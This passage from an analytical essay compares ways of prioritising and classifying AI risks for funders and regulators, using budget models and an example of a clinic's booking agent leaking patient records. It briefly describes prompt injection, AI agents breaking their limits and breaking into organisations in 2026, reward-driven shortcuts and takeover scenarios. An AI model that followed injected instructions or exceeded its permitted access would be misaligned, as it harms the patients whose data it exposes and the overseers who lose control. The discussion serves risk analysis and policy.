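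Work on one risk can also make another worse, as in Amodei's example of a surveillance state that grows out of the fight against terrorism. In the ordered world, spending 30 units on B and 60 on C is still better than spending all 90 on C, unless the spending on B adds more than 30 to C's unprepared cost. That is half of C's original cost, so in this example the funder should drop B only if the side effect is severe.

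A harder problem is that large losses don't add up. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, imagine two disasters, each certain to strike eventually and halve what people can consume. If only one were coming, society would give up 33% of its consumption to avert it. With both coming, it would give up 40% to avert one, because a further loss hurts people more when they are already poorer. But it would give up only 60% to avert both, rather than the 80% that adding the two would suggest. If averting each disaster cost 35% of consumption, the best policy would be to avert one and accept the other, even though either project looks worthwhile when judged alone.

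They also describe a case with three catastrophes. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first, and averting all three would be better still. But the best choice is to avert the second and third and accept the first. So neither "fund the worst risk first" nor "fund the earliest risk first" is a general law. Funding the worst risk first works in this section's budget example because the budget is fixed and the losses add up.

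Martin and Pindyck accept ordinary cost-benefit reasoning when projects are few and small relative to the economy. Current spending on AI risks is that small, so paying for one defence hardly affects whether society can afford another. But the losses could be large enough that the possibility of C makes preventing B worth more than the example suggests.

### The value of waiting

Economists have a good argument for not spending too soon. Work from the 1980s and 1990s showed that a firm should usually want more than a small expected profit before making an investment it can't reverse, because the ability to wait is valuable. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) draws on this work to model how firms adopt AI. *Metis AI* (2026) recounts a related point that Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made about environmental decisions in 1974, when they called the benefit of keeping choices open until better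 information arrives "quasi-option value".

In the three-risk example, the funder could save the first 30 units and spend 60 in period 2. If the deadlines come in order, waiting doesn't increase the loss, because the funder can still put 30 into B and 60 into C. If all the deadlines fall at the end of period 1, the loss is 100 instead of 70. With a 30% chance of that happening, waiting adds 9 units to the expected loss, so the funder should wait only if the information gained by waiting is worth more than 9.

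The funder often doesn't need to leave the money idle. Suppose there are two approaches to C, only one of which works, and nobody will know which until period 2. The funder can spend the first period's money on B, which doesn't have this uncertainty, and the rest on C once the right approach is known. If the deadlines come in order, the loss is 40, compared with an average of 46.2 if the funder starts by guessing at C, even if they adjust after a wrong guess. If all the deadlines come early, both plans have an expected loss of 85. This is a small example of Ord's nearsightedness, and it favours funding B first. But if the funder were 80% sure of the right approach to C, starting with C would be better whenever the chance of all the deadlines coming early was above about 22%.

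Gan finds that a long wait before starting extra safety research is worthwhile only if the research becomes more productive over time and earlier knowledge becomes obsolete. In the model, a developer has 12 months to devote to this research and chooses when to take them during an 18-month development run. If knowledge keeps its value, starting immediately is best, even when stronger models make the research three times as productive by the end. If half the knowledge becomes obsolete but productivity doesn't rise, waiting about two months gains almost nothing. If both happen, starting in month 9 cuts the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for starting immediately. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), finds that committing to a fixed rule before anyone knows how safety research works has little downside in the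 cases tested, unless the research also makes models more capable.

For a funder, waiting for a firm arrival date is much riskier than waiting for a trial that can show which defence works. Ord argues that the uncertainty about when AI will transform the world is unlikely to go away until it is happening, and by then only crude responses will be left.

Funders who can save also choose how fast to spend. An early model, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, recommends investing everything while human-level AI is very unlikely within the decade, then spending about 3% of the money a year as the expected date approaches. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) recommended spending at least 5% a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They thought funders were spending at most 3% at the time. In the three-risk example, if the deadlines come early,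 a funder who could spend all 90 units in period 1 would lose 40 instead of 70.

Even a funder with fixed instalments can change plans between periods. Suppose the funder splits the first 30 units evenly, in case everything arrives at once, and then sees that only A's deadline has passed. The main reason for the even split has now gone. If the funder puts 15 of the remaining units on B and 45 on C, the final loss is 41.6. The loss is 56.8 only if the funder keeps splitting evenly after period 1.

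## Other ways to classify AI risks

The budget examples needed a date for each risk, and nobody has reliable dates. Several researchers classify AI risks without using dates. To compare their schemes, suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to book appointments, and the agent sends 500 patients' medical records to an outside company's software.

The staged framing has no clear place for the clinic agent's leak of private data. The leak isn't bias, and it is misuse only if somebody made the agent do it, and loss of control only if the clinic could not readily stop it. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei put privacy among the short-term risks and systems that act in the world among the long-term ones, so an agent that leaks private data would fit both categories.

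### Sorting by cause

Bengio and colleagues sort risks by what causes them. Malicious use is harm people deliberately cause with AI. Malfunctions are failures of the system itself, from invented legal citations to a catastrophic loss of control. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of capable AI across society and the economy, for example when it changes the demand for workers. The plain failures in the mid-2026 batch of incidents fitted none of the three stages. They do fit this scheme, although bias has no section of its own.

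The clinic's leak is probably a malfunction. Bengio and colleagues list a very similar documented failure, in which an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. But they also describe prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website or database and the agent follows them. If that is why the clinic's agent sent the records, the cause is malicious use, though the patients have lost the same privacy. The cause matters to a regulator because it affects the remedy. Either way, the clinic needs better testing and tighter limits on what the agent can reach. If there was an attack, it also needs defences against hostile instructions, and the police can look for the attacker.

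The evidence for each kind of risk, as Bengio and colleagues assessed it up to December 2025, is uneven.

| Cause | Risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams, blackmail and fake intimate images | Many documented cases, but little systematic data on how common they are |
| Malicious use | Manipulation | As persuasive as human writing in experiments, but not yet widespread in real use |
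| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI, with an unknown effect on the number of attacks |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical weapons | One model beat 94% of experts at solving problems with virology procedures, but studies disagree about how much models help novices |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems | Documented harm, including wrong diagnoses and financial losses |
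| Malfunctions | Loss of control, in the narrow sense | Early signs of the relevant abilities, mostly in laboratory tests |
| Systemic risks | Jobs | No effect on overall employment in US and Danish studies, but signs of fewer jobs for young workers in the most exposed occupations |
| Systemic risks | Human autonomy | Early signs that relying on AI weakens critical thinking |

Classifying AI risks by cause puts harms that were already happening in the same category as harms that might be years away. Malicious use includes both fraud and engineered pandemics, and malfunctions include both a wrong diagnosis and an AI takeover. A funder therefore can't give either category a single arrival date.

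Some of this evidence has since changed. AI agents broke into real organisations in 2026, so failures of control now happen outside the laboratory, though none was catastrophic. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a mostly Chinese writing team, cites Bank of Korea research on jobs. The bank found that employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of the lost jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. It could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring.

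Cause alone also doesn't show how bad a risk is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses three similar causes but adds a scale of severity. Individual and local risks, such as leaks of personal data and biased hiring, affect particular people or communities. Catastrophic risks affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, and existential ones leave humanity permanently unable to recover. This scale lets a funder distinguish the clinic's leak from a takeover even if both began with an AI system ignoring its instructions. But Grey and Segerie warn that most real risks have several causes, and that many of the more than 1,600 risks in one catalogue don't fit neatly into a single category.

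Neither scheme ranks the risks for funders. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations because their task was to summarise the science for governments, which would draw their own conclusions.

### Sorting by where a risk originates

Another approach classifies risks by the stage of an AI system's life at which they arise. Misalignment originates in training, misuse in deployment, and systemic risks in the system's spread through the economy, as when whole industries come to depend on systems that nobody can properly oversee. Competition makes every stage more dangerous because it gives companies a reason to cut testing short.

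This scheme puts misalignment before misuse, the reverse of the staged framing. But its steps describe the life of one model, and developers are always training some models while the public uses others, so the risks will almost certainly not arrive in that order. A fairly weak model already on sale could help somebody cause a disaster years before any model can escape human control.

The leak could originate at any of the three steps:

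- Training may have rewarded the agent for finishing its tasks by whatever route worked.
- The clinic may have given the agent access to medical records when it only needed the appointment book.
- Hundreds of clinics may have bought the same agent, so that one flaw exposes all their patients.

Each possibility calls for a check at a different time. A regulator could require tests before release, limits on access at installation, and later a count of how many clinics rely on one supplier. That count is easy to neglect because no single clinic can see the problem. The World Internet Conference report describes a similar worry in finance, where a few companies supply most of the chips, cloud services and models behind generative AI, and a failure at one could disrupt many banks at once.

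The scheme's weakness is that harm can happen before the stage at which a regulator expects it. A regulator who checked models only when they went on sale would have missed the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because that model was only for internal use.

### Risks that make other risks worse

The schemes so far assign each risk to one category, but some of the worst outcomes could come from several risks together. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, accidents in organisations, and "rogue AIs" that people can't control. It also describes how one source can contribute to another. In one example, companies in a race spend less on information security, a model leaks, and somebody with bad intentions gets hold of it.

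Suppose, for illustration, that a company's model has a 10% chance of leaking each year, and that whoever gets it has a 50% chance of doing serious harm. The yearly risk of serious harm from a leak is then 5%. If a race leads the company to cut its security and the chance of a leak doubles to 20%, the risk rises to 10%, even though there are no more criminals and the model is no more capable. A funder who cared only about misuse might then do best to pay for the company's security.

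The clinic's leak could be part of a similar chain. A software company rushes its booking agent to market ahead of a rival and skips a security review, and the agent sends out the records. Criminals then use the medical details to make a scam call more convincing.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that work on existential risk should include broad measures as well as targeted projects, such as research on controlling AI. This is partly because a society that ignores ongoing harm may come to treat it as normal and "drift into danger". However, showing that ongoing harm is linked to catastrophe doesn't show that the link is strong. They describe plausible chains of events but don't estimate how likely they are. If a leak in a clinic raises the chance of catastrophe by one part in a billion, preventing it is worthwhile for the patients' sake but not as protection against catastrophe.

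Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe. In the usual "decisive" picture, an existential catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In the "accumulative" picture, a series of lesser disruptions gradually weakens institutions, markets and trust, until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. The harms Kasirzadeh lists include leaks of personal data, discrimination, disinformation and cyberattacks.

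If this is right, problems in the first stage of the staged framing may help cause the serious ones, so they are not just minor problems to deal with first. On this account, a single leak from a clinic would hardly matter, but thousands of leaks might if patients stopped trusting hospitals and then ignored their advice during an epidemic.

Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast a society repairs them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a society collapses after 100 units of damage and that AI does 5 units a year. If institutions repair 3 units a year, the damage reaches 100 after 50 years. If they repair 5, it never builds up. Kasirzadeh does not try to locate the critical threshold, and nobody has measured the rate of repair, so regulators can't yet use the theory to tell a dangerous build-up from an ordinary series of harmful events. The theory does give a reason to spend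 money on repair as well as prevention.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, also considers several risks, including catastrophic misuse, loss of control, concentration of power and a shift towards authoritarian countries. Its author, who has ties to OpenAI and Harvard, guesses that if the arrival of very advanced AI goes badly, it will be a "hot mess" with no single cause, much as the First World War grew out of several pressures and one trigger.

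In the essay's example, people blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies keep it for their richest customers. Terrorists then carry out an AI-assisted attack, and the US government withdraws new models from general use. America and China develop AI in secret, and one of them, believing it has a temporary lead, is tempted to strike first. Even if each step had a 50% chance of following the one before, the whole chain would be very unlikely. But the essay's claim is about messy failures in general, which could happen through a great many different chains.

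The essay is most useful to a regulator where it shows how remedies can conflict. Keeping powerful models away from the public makes terrorism harder but leaves more power with the few people who still have access. Protecting the clinic's data creates a similar conflict. If the agent's supplier deletes every record of what the agent does, there is less for anyone to steal, but a user who is designing a weapon is harder to notice. The author suggests letting AI monitors read the records under strict limits, with no human access. That might work, though each monitor would be another AI system with access to the patients' data.

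### Preparing for harm whatever its cause

If nobody can predict which AI risk will strike or how several might combine, a government can prepare to cope with harm in general. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and they call their policy resilience. It means acting before harm occurs so that shocks cause harm less often and less severely. A shock might be the theft of a powerful model or a sudden improvement in hackers' abilities.

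They group the measures by how much each depends on a forecast:

1. Protecting the foundations of society, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building the capacity to respond, for example by hiring technical experts into government and requiring developers to be more open.
3. Direct defences that help in any future, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
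4. Measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control, such as encouraging openly available models.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the first three groups as "no regret" policies and hope that people with very different views of AI can support them. They recommend the fourth group too, but cautiously and with a readiness to change course.

For the clinic, resilience means that the agent can reach only the records it needs, that somebody notices the leak quickly, and that the clinic tells patients in time for them to watch for scams. These measures help whether a bug or a hacker caused the leak.

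Narayanan and Kapoor don't simply weigh up the probabilities, because estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are personal judgements that vary enormously. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there is no comparable record or precise model for AI catastrophes. They also think a compromise between the two camps wouldn't work, because some measures that protect against one future make another more dangerous.

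This is a strong argument for the first three groups, but it has two gaps. "No regret" measures still cost money, so a government with a fixed budget has to choose between an early warning system and more technical staff. Resilience also works best against harm that a society survives. Grey and Segerie point out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, so it has to be prevented.

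Narayanan and Kapoor reply that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They expect organisations to give a system important work only after it has behaved well in less critical settings. In their example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would face "immediate shutdown and redesign". In 2026, however, OpenAI's agents kept breaking their limits for weeks before the company shut them down, which weakens this reply. But Hugging Face itself noticed the break-in, as a resilient organisation should.

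Governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why in a 2026 follow-up, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* The World Internet Conference report offers some evidence of the result. Its team examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

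### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

People can support the same policy for opposite reasons. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, says their policy conclusions may be correct precisely because AI is not normal. If AI is unusually dangerous, the critique argues, a country can't safely slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

Stix and Maas propose that people concerned about present-day harm and people concerned about advanced AI can work together without first agreeing on which danger is greater or when it will arrive. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle a practical question and leave the theory behind it open. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute has no resolution in sight. One of their examples is the Universal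 Declaration of Human Rights.

The two camps might both support a rule that limits how much personal data the clinic's agent can collect. One might want to protect patients from surveillance and manipulation, while the other might fear that a future government could use the same tools to make its own values permanent. Stix and Maas suggest similar cooperation on military AI, disinformation, and norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

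Stix and Maas support the proposal with historical examples. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited them. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, Stix and Maas argue, lost a chance to shape policy. A few selected cases can't show that unity caused the successes, but it is plausible that politicians listen more readily to experts who agree on what they want.

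Stix and Maas acknowledge three drawbacks. Such an agreement can collapse unexpectedly because nobody has worked out exactly what it covers. The two camps might both support the data rule until somebody proposed deleting the agent's activity records. One side would welcome the deletion for privacy, while the other would want to keep the records as evidence of dangerous behaviour. An early agreement can also cut short a debate that would have produced a better policy. Finally, the agreement may have little substance, since everyone can support "responsible AI development", but a certification scheme with named safety tests would show whether they agree.

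Funders can use this classification to find projects with wide support, which are more likely to survive a change of government. The risk is that unpopular work loses funding. Research on controlling superintelligent systems, for example, may matter to only one camp but could still be worth doing.

### What to do first

Someone who favours the staged framing could reasonably argue that a regulator with one team and one budget has to start somewhere, and can't tell where from a list of causes or connections. The staged framing at least gives the regulator an order to work in, with bias first, then misuse, then loss of control.

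The World Internet Conference report makes the most direct attempt to order the work without setting dates. After sorting risks by their impact, it ranks situations by urgency and possible consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Consequences depend on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. The last column below adapts the clinic example to each situation.

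| Urgency | Possible consequences | Priority | Version of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly local | Contain the harm quickly | Attackers are using the same trick on one clinic after another |
| Lower | Widespread and gradual | Monitor over the long term and adjust | Patients across the country slowly become less willing to confide in doctors |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Test before deployment and keep a way to intervene | An agent is about to get access to a whole nation's genetic data |
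| Lower | Local and easy to correct | Routine checks | One patient receives somebody else's appointment reminder |

This classification is better than putting all AI risks in a single order, because two leaks can need quite different treatment. But it has no numerical thresholds, so two regulators could put the same leak in different rows.

Judging how long people have to intervene also brings timing back in. A distant risk may already be urgent if the defence against it takes a long time to build, but working that out requires a forecast, as it does with if-then commitments. If the regulator ignores the time needed to build the defence, following the table's advice to monitor the risk could use up that time.

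Slow and expensive defences do need some estimate of when risks will arrive, as defenders of staging argue, but they don't need the risks to arrive in a fixed order. The dates hardly matter for many cheap defences. A clinic, for example, can limit its AI agent to the appointment book today, which would protect medical records from both the agent's mistakes and a hacker.
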